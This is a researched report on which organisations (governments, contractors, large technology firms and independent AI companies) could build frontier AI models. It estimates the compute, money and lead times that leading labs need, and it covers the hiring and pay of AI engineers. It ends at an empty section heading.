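# Who can compete in frontier AI development: governments, contractors and technology firms

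## What competing at the frontier means, and who the candidates are

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models whose measured abilities match or come close to the best that exist at the time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing prose, programming or operating a computer, while most earlier AI systems did one job each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind, built by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively.

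The state directed the development of earlier strategic technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, which its army ran, and put men on the moon through NASA. Private firms did much of the work on both, but the government set the goals and supplied the money. In AI, companies set the goals and raise the money, and governments have mostly come in later, as regulators and customers. This raises the question of whether a government could build frontier models itself or have a contractor do it, and, if not, who else could join the leading companies.

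### How a frontier model comes about

The work starts with research. Engineers test changes to a model's design, data and training, mostly in experiments much smaller than the final product, and keep what works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the computing OpenAI did for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. An entrant therefore has to budget for this research as well as for the run that produces the finished model.

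Staff next collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The training run then passes those examples through the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the training software adjusts them a little whenever the model gets an example wrong. This first round, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by an independent team with advice from more than 100 experts.

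Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet very useful. Developers make it useful through further training, called post-training. They show the model worked examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, and in mathematics or programming reward answers that software can check. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of labour, and developers alternate it with tests until the model does what they want. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from making models larger.

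The developer then adds an interface, filters against harmful requests and connections to other software to the model. It releases the result to users and keeps fixing problems as they appear. Running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks is called inference, and is itself a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so an organisation that could never do the training run may still be able to do later stages.

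Compute is the computing power available for training and running models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI, in *AI Models*, calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers often don't disclose these totals, so many published figures are estimates. Estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty.

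A stock of chips, as opposed to a single training run, is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. A laboratory with one million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Because the conversion uses peak speeds, it doesn't account for how well engineers keep the chips busy, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ a good deal in how much computing they actually do.

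### Four kinds of candidate

OpenAI and Anthropic belong on the list of who might build frontier models, though the usual list includes only governments, contractors and big technology firms.

Government agencies and national laboratories are the candidates people have in mind when they talk about a new Manhattan Project. A national laboratory is a government-funded research centre. In the United States, contractors usually run these laboratories, so state and private work are already hard to separate there.

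A contractor is a private company that a government hires to build, adapt or run systems. In December 2026 the British government named the first two winners under a £180 million procurement programme. Arondite, a defence technology company, will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, including at the front line, and Doubleword will try to make the compute the state uses cheaper and more efficient. Both companies keep the intellectual property they create, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither job amounts to training a frontier model. Arondite's role is close to that of an integrator, a contractor that connects other companies' models to a customer's data and procedures.

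Large technology firms such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for AI development with money from their other businesses. Those four and Oracle also owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A firm's AI laboratory may get only part of its parent's compute, though. Google rents much of its compute to other companies or uses it internally for other purposes, so its laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only a share.

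An independent AI company's main business is its own models, and it rents much of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Google therefore both supplies Anthropic and competes with it directly. An independent company can lose its hardware or its funding in a way that Google cannot, so it makes sense to judge it separately.

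The categories overlap slightly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only independent developer that owned most of its compute. The rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, and now rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The list deliberately excludes universities. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (December 2024), Klyman, Bao and colleagues judged that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry. They note that in a single week that year, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000.

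### Who makes notable models now

Until 2014, academia produced more notable models each year than anyone else, according to Klyman and colleagues. In 2023, industry produced 51, academia 15 and governments two.

The figures for 2025 come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The report takes its data from Epoch AI. The first edition of the relevant chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), used the data as of February, and the revised edition used the data as of April.

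| Who made the model | 2025 models, data of 12 February 2026 | 2025 models, data of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 93 |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5 |
| Academia | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 102 |
| Industry's share | 91.6% | 91.2% |

Seven models joined the list in ten weeks, but industry's share hardly changed. Governments have no separate row, so any model a government made alone would presumably be one of the two under "other". Within industry, a few companies dominate. OpenAI made 20 of the models, Google 14 and the Chinese group Alibaba 11. The threefold list omits OpenAI, which made the most models.

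"Notable" is a looser word than "frontier", and the 91% is easy to over-read. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of several criteria:

- the best performance of its time, typically on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
- more than 5,000 citations (another of Epoch AI's pages has 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the costliest model's if that is more;
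- over a million monthly users;
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Many of the 102 models were never candidates for the best general-purpose model in the world. GraphCast, for example, forecasts weather. A count gives each of these models the same weight as OpenAI's flagship.

Epoch AI includes a model only if reliable documentation of it exists, so its database would omit one that a company or an intelligence agency kept entirely to itself. Less prominent models can take months to be added, and coverage is best for language and image models. The 91% figure is solid evidence about who publishes important AI models, but it is no evidence either way about classified work.

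Epoch AI also has a narrower category, "frontier" models, which were among the top ten by training compute when they were released. This is easy to measure, but a large training run can produce a mediocre model, and a model's abilities matter more than its training compute when judging an entrant.

### Leading, following and using

Whether an organisation can compete depends on which of three things it is trying to do.

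Leading means building frontier models and continuing to do so as the best models improve. Keeping up is the hard part. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. An entrant that spent those two years matching the compute OpenAI had at the start would have finished with about a seventeenth of what OpenAI had by then.

Developers that follow within months train their own models to the level the leaders had reached some months earlier. This costs less than leading because the leaders have already shown what is possible. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, whose fine-tuning by this method reportedly cost about $10,000. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training.

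Many of the best-known followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Leading AI companies* that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may be wider or narrower in other fields. Followers also have to work out much of the training process themselves, because developers did not release the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025.

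Using AI means running or adapting models that others built. The most common route is an application programming interface (API), which developers used to release 47 of the 102 models. The developer keeps the model on its own or rented machines and answers requests over the network. API users get the newest models but depend on the developer continuing to provide access. Users of open-weight models need their own or rented chips for inference and get an older model, but nobody outside can switch it off. A six-month lag hardly matters for sorting tax returns, but it might matter a great deal in cyber defence.

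South Korea shows how much the answer depends on the level. Its government is preparing a national project, a programme in which a government starts and directs the building of advanced AI and pools resources for it. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that work should begin in March 2027. According to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the budget is 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and participating companies must match the public money.

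South Korea's project almost certainly cannot lead. Even if each chip matched twenty H100s, the fleet would come to 200,000 H100e. If the companies' money doubled that, it would still be less than a quarter of the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. South Korea is far from leading even though it made eight notable models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China. The government's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which puts the project at the level of following, and it has a real chance of achieving that. A Korean ministry that only needs a capable model can download one today.

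The first things to check for any entrant are computing power and money, because they are the easiest to count and a shortage of either rules out a large training run. People come next, since chips are of little use without engineers who know how to train models on them. After that, it makes sense to consider the candidates one at a time: technology firms and independent AI companies, then governments, contractors, and countries other than the United States. The last question is who directs whom, because a government that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to give orders to a company that can.

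## Measuring the computing power and money an entrant needs

Companies rarely publish the number of chips they use. They announce gigawatts of electricity, orders for hardware and contracts worth billions of dollars, and nobody can compare these figures until they share a unit. Four steps get from an announcement to a usable number:

1. Count the chips that are running now and that the entrant may use, whether it owns or rents them.
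2. Convert the total to H100e.
3. Subtract the chips that do other work, such as serving cloud customers or choosing advertisements.
4. Compare what remains with what the leaders had on the same date.

### Counting and converting the chips

Only running chips can train a model, and fewer chips are running than have been sold. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that point if chips take three months to get from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. Delays vary a lot. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year, but overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months.

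Contracted computing power is even further from being usable. Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published in October 2026, describes its deals for future compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $782 billion to $807 billion. A month earlier Reuters had reported at least $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic left its own total blank, and the reporters combined minimum payments, upper limits and estimates in different ways. Suppliers won't deliver some of the chips until 2028 to 2031. Counting announced capacity as if it existed would badly overstate Anthropic's computing power, and it would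 overstate a new entrant's by more, because the entrant may have only announcements.

Conversion to H100e can also go wrong when speeds are measured in different number formats. AI chips mostly work with short, imprecise numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, and the usual rankings of supercomputers, including those at national laboratories, use 64-bit speed. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but only about 67 trillion 64-bit ones. A supercomputer with 15,000 H100s would therefore have a 64-bit rating of about 10^18 operations a second. Dividing that rating by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 500 H100e, roughly a thirtieth of the correct figure. Comparing a company's 8-bit total with a supercomputer's 64-bit rating is the same mistake. It's safer to use the number and type of chips in the machine than its headline speed.

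### Working it through for OpenAI

OpenAI is the easiest company to do this for because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI converted the last figure to about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from September, gives the calculation in detail. In simplified form it goes like this:

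- An H100 in a data centre accounts for about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A megawatt therefore runs about 690 of them.
- A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt runs about 480 GB200s, which equal about 1,210 H100e.
- OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Old and new chips together then average about 890 H100e per megawatt.
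- Epoch AI adjusts the 1,900 megawatts up to 1,950, to allow for errors in the disclosed figure. Multiplying 1,950 by 890 gives about 1.74 million H100e.

The estimate depends partly on what OpenAI meant by power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI counted only computing equipment. If OpenAI also counted cooling and the rest of the building, the estimate drops by up to 30%. Epoch AI's 90% range, which accounts for this and the other uncertainties, is 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

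Spending provides a check on the estimate based on power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, given rental prices at the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. The 2025 figure is probably right to within about 25%, which is precise enough to tell whether an entrant has anywhere near OpenAI's computing power.

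OpenAI used half of its compute for inference in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training. An entrant without customers could therefore match OpenAI's 2025 research effort with about half of OpenAI's fleet, but it would lack the revenue that the other half brings in.

Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise the total by up to 25%, but leaving them out seems right for judging who can compete, since OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

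### What the largest laboratories use

The table gives Epoch AI's September estimates for the end of 2025. Each share is the median divided by the 12 million to 16 million H100e then running worldwide.

| Laboratory | Median, million H100e | 90% range, million H100e | Share of running compute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% | An estimated share of Google's chips |
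| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% | A leaked OpenAI memo, and estimates of individual sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% | SpaceX's disclosures and satellite images |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or between 38% and 51% of the chips running at the time. So at least half of the world's AI compute was probably used for something other than building or running these five laboratories' models. The table covers only American developers because Epoch AI hasn't yet estimated Chinese ones in the same way.

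The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have had more computing power. Anthropic's figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, and OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity. But evidence from individual sites supports the estimate. Epoch AI puts the capacity of one Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at about 470,000 H100e. However, Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

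### Owning chips and using them

The number of chips a parent company owns is a poor measure of the computing power available to its AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, of which 69%, or 3.4 million, were running. According to Google's finance chief, about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half, mostly through sales of Gemini to businesses, and 57% of the rest. Combined, these shares equal 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e.

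Counting all of Google's compute as Google DeepMind's would triple the estimate for that laboratory, and the same error would more than double the estimate for Meta's. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had 1.7 million running, but roughly half of those 1.7 million ran the systems that pick posts and advertisements for its users. The ranges for both laboratories are wide because neither company publishes how it divides its compute between AI development and other uses.

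An independent AI company's computing power should be measured by the chips it rents. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic would pay SpaceX, xAI's owner, $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The two companies have since expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

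These chips now count toward Anthropic's total instead of xAI's. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the original rental left about 1.1 million for xAI. Google was due to start renting about 280,000 more in October.

An analyst also has to ask how long the entrant can keep its rented chips. The original SpaceX agreement let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to the company's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Under the enlarged deals, that right begins when the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are much firmer. They run to 2033 and 2036, and Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. It is also setting up data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, but it will lease the compute from partners who secure the land, power and buildings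 (Forlini).

### What a year at the frontier costs

The price of the final training run is the figure people quote most often, but on its own it greatly understates the cost of competing in frontier AI. The size of a run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the engineers achieve, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 60 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the engineers achieve 30% of that. The run comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly what H100s cost to rent in 2024, it costs about $290 million.

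That agrees with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for developing a leading system. But the developer also needs a cluster for the run. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, a forum post from June 2025, puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at $5 billion to $7 billion, and the price of its 2025 successor, with 100,000 chips of the GB200 generation, at $7 billion to $11 billion. These are one person's estimates, so the exact amounts deserve some caution, but buying a cluster still costs much more than renting it for two months.

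Research costs even more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, with about $8 billion going to compute and $11 billion to staff, data and everything else. The $290 million run would be 1.5% of the $19 billion. OpenAI spent about $8 billion more on compute for inference. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that is mainly shared AI research but also includes some legal, personnel and charitable costs. An entrant needed a research budget of between $15 billion and $20 billion to work on the scale of these two companies in 2025.

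It would need more now, because spending on compute has grown very fast:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | About $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $8.95 billion in the first half |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The $50 billion is a planned figure that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony. Anthropic's 2026 figure comes from its prospectus and includes some infrastructure. More than half of it, $5.6 billion, was for the second quarter.

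Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's accounts that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion of its compute bill on serving paying customers and at most $0.6 billion on free users. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that rate, a competitor with no customers would need about $12 billion a year for compute alone.

The price an entrant pays per chip depends heavily on how soon it wants the chips. In August 2025, three-year contracts for Nvidia chips cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, or $11 billion to $14 billion a year for a million H100e. Google's 2026 deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, costs about $4.50 per H100e-hour, or $39 billion a year for a million. The two prices come from different dates and contract terms, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Epoch AI reports that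 rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic's prospectus describes compute bought at short notice as typically more expensive, so a newcomer in a hurry should expect to pay closer to the higher price.

### Who pays

The largest technology firms pay for AI chips and data centres out of the profits of their other businesses. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on these to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The firms building the most have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. They are unlikely to sustain that growth from profits alone unless AI starts to earn much more.

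Capex is not directly comparable to a laboratory's compute bill, since it buys assets that last for years and are used for many kinds of work, including work for competitors. Adding Microsoft's capex to OpenAI's spending would also count some chips twice, because part of OpenAI's rent pays for hardware that Microsoft bought.

Anthropic now covers much of its cost from revenue. For each dollar it spent on compute, it earned $0.40 in revenue at the start of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, although it still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of this was not a cash loss. Of the total, $72.4 billion came mainly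 from a rise in its valuation, because investors hold notes that they can exchange for its shares, and accounting rules treat the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that investors have supplied Anthropic with $141 billion, of which it still has $131 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the company's largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, while revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly, investors will have to pay the difference. The share sale could raise up to $100 billion, enough for about one year of those payments.

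OpenAI's accounts aren't public, so nobody outside can do the same sums for it with much confidence.

A new entrant doesn't have the revenue to pay for its computing power, so a profitable parent company, patient investors or taxpayers have to pay until it has a model that customers prefer to the existing ones. Anthropic was a far smaller company when it bought, 12 to 18 months in advance, the computing capacity that now earns its revenue. An entrant would have to take a similar risk with nothing to sell.

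### Why the bar keeps rising

An entrant needs to be compared with the leaders as they will be when its own chips start running, because their compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

Construction makes the chase harder. Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to turn money into working compute, and the answer depends on the amount:

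| Investment in compute | What the entrant has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
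| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time needed to open a site. An entrant that decides at the end of 2026 to build a 2 GW site, slightly more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, would open it in late 2028 or 2029. If OpenAI's forecast holds, the company will have passed 10 GW at least a year before that, with newer and more efficient chips.

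xAI built faster, finishing the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that enough political will and upfront money, as in an "AI Manhattan Project", could shorten the wait. Meta's Hyperion site is slower and will likely take four to five years. Money doesn't remove the delay. Anthropic has $131 billion and still says its customers demand more compute than it can get.

Epoch AI expected lead times to slow the leaders down as well. That slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and the company planned to triple its spending in 2026. The total supply of chips looks like a firmer limit. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more slowly than OpenAI's. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs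 every year while the total only triples. They reach about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip industry.

This would slow the growth in the computing power and money an entrant needs, but I wouldn't count on it to help newcomers, who would be trying to rent or buy chips after two customers had taken most of the supply.

### Falling costs and the two effects

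The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls over time, even as the cost of leading the field rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

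The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls for two reasons. Chips improve, so the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes less computation. In image classification, the amount required halved every nine months. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency and distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets.

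A small example with invented numbers shows how they work together. Suppose that a dollar buys ten times as much effective training after three years. (The two rates above would give about 45 times, so this is cautious.) Three developers keep their budgets constant:

| Developer | Budget for training | Effective training now | Effective training in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | 100 units | 1,000 units |
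| Follower | $100 million | 10 units | 100 units |
| Small laboratory | $10 million | 1 unit | 10 units |

The access effect cuts the price of 100 units from $1 billion to $100 million, so the follower reaches the level where the leader began. Meanwhile, the performance effect has taken the leader to 1,000 units, still ten times the follower's level.

In practice, leaders increase their budgets over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that the cost of the hardware for the largest training run has tripled each year. If the leader in the example tripled its spending each year, it would spend $27 billion in the third year and get 27,000 units, 270 times as many as the follower. The gap in ability would be much smaller, because each further increase in training compute tends to improve a model by less.

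xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. From that year's trends, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would pass that mark by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also projected that the hardware for the largest single training run would cost about $200 billion by then, or $30 billion if investment stalled.

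Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms and uses only the models it trains itself. The first assumption overstates followers' capabilities, since leading companies keep many of their improvements secret. Followers can also download open-weight models and learn from stronger ones by distillation, so the second assumption understates what they can do.

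Followers catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them very little since. In direct contests, such as automated trading, a slight lead can be worth a great deal, so an entrant has to pay the rising price of building a frontier system.

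## Judging whether an entrant can hire and keep the people

An entrant with chips and money still needs engineers who can use them well, and small differences in skill are expensive at this scale. In the earlier example, a training run took 60 days and cost $290 million with the chips running at 30% of their top speed. A less experienced team that managed only 20% would need 90 days and about $435 million for the same run. If the run then failed because nobody had noticed an early fault, the team would have to pay for much of it again.

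Engineers learn to manage a training run on 100,000 chips mainly by doing it, and almost all of the people who have had the chance were working for companies. A common argument for leaving the work to companies, that the best software talent is in the private sector, is therefore much closer to the truth for frontier training than for software in general. Intelligence agencies employ excellent cryptographers, and national laboratories write some very demanding simulation programs.

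Nobody has published a reliable count of these people. *Why The AI Race Hinges On Elite Talent* (Chu, 2025), a commentary from the law firm Goodwin Procter, describes a limited worldwide pool but gives no number. Developers' contributor lists range from about 200 names for a DeepSeek model to several thousand for Google's Gemini, and they include many people who did supporting work. Probably hundreds of people have made the main technical decisions on a frontier run.

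### Where new AI PhDs go

The best-documented evidence on AI talent covers a much wider group, people who have just finished a doctorate. The table shows where new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities found work, using survey data that Stanford HAI reproduces. The government figures are the total minus industry and academia.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
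| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

AI researchers' move to industry began before 2010. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced it in a 2023 *Science* paper, which MIT Sloan summarises. In 2004, industry hired only 21% of new AI PhDs. The number of AI faculty hired by companies also rose eightfold from its 2006 level.

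Industry's share of new PhDs has fallen since 2022, and Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. But companies hired slightly more of them in 2024 than in 2022. The total grew by 80, and universities hired 66 of the additional graduates. The figures don't show whether companies wanted fewer PhDs or universities competed harder.

They also give every graduate the same weight, although companies compete hardest for a few. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. So companies could take a smaller share of graduates and still get most of the ones they want. Some of the most sought-after researchers don't appear in the table, such as Matt Deitke, who had dropped out of the University of Washington before Meta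 recruited him in 2025 at age 24.

Government's share of graduates is so small that these limitations hardly matter. If all nine of the 2024 graduates who took government jobs had joined one laboratory, and nine more joined every year, the laboratory would need more than 30 years to recruit 300. It would have to hire experienced people from companies and compete with those companies on pay.

### The federal pay ceiling and company offers

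US law limits both the salaries and the total yearly pay of federal employees. The 2026 limits are in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), a memo to the heads of federal agencies. Salaries on the General Schedule, which covers most white-collar civil servants, stop at $197,200. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified system for appraising performance. With bonuses and other additions, someone in such a post can receive at most $292,300 in a year, which is the vice president's salary.

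Company pay is harder to establish because most of the figures come from press reports about private contracts. Fortune (2025) puts pay for Meta's research scientists at $305,000 for mid-level roles to $581,000 for senior ones. Even the bottom of that range is above the federal maximum. Meta's research engineers can earn up to $440,000 in base salary, and stock and bonuses can double or triple the total. The best-known offer, made to Deitke, was worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

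| Pay | Amount a year | Multiple of the federal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Federal maximum, including bonuses (2026) | $292,300 | 1 |
| Meta research engineer, highest basic salary (2025) | $440,000 | 1.5 |
| The same engineer with stock and bonuses | $880,000 to $1.3 million | 3 to 4.5 |
| Deitke's reported offer, averaged over four years | $62.5 million | 214 |

The last row is a poor guide to what an ordinary frontier engineer is paid. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, reportedly received $200 million over several years, but packages of this size are rare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the figure was total compensation for some new hires, and that the company was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles,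 according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

The pay gap between government and industry also predates Meta's hiring spree. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top pay in AI at about $500,000 by 2017 and over $700,000 around 2023. It also reports that OpenAI tried to keep recruiters from taking its staff by offering more stock than its competitors, letting new employees take ownership of it sooner, and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. The largest of those bonuses is five times the most a federal scientist can earn in a year.

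Companies can justify such sums because a good idea is worth more to a developer with more compute. OpenAI's research compute cost $8 billion in 2025, so an idea that cut that bill by 1% would have saved it $80 million. The same idea would save $5 million at a laboratory that spent $500 million. So a small entrant would be unwise to match Meta's best offers even if it had the cash.

A government committed to competing at the frontier could afford the salaries. Hiring 300 engineers at $1 million a year each and ten leaders at $50 million each would cost $800 million, about 4% to 5% of the $15 billion to $20 billion that a frontier research budget required in 2025. The difficulty is legal and political. Congress would have to let an agency pay hundreds of its employees more than the president, who earns $400,000, and defend that decision to all other federal employees.

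### Barriers that higher pay wouldn't remove

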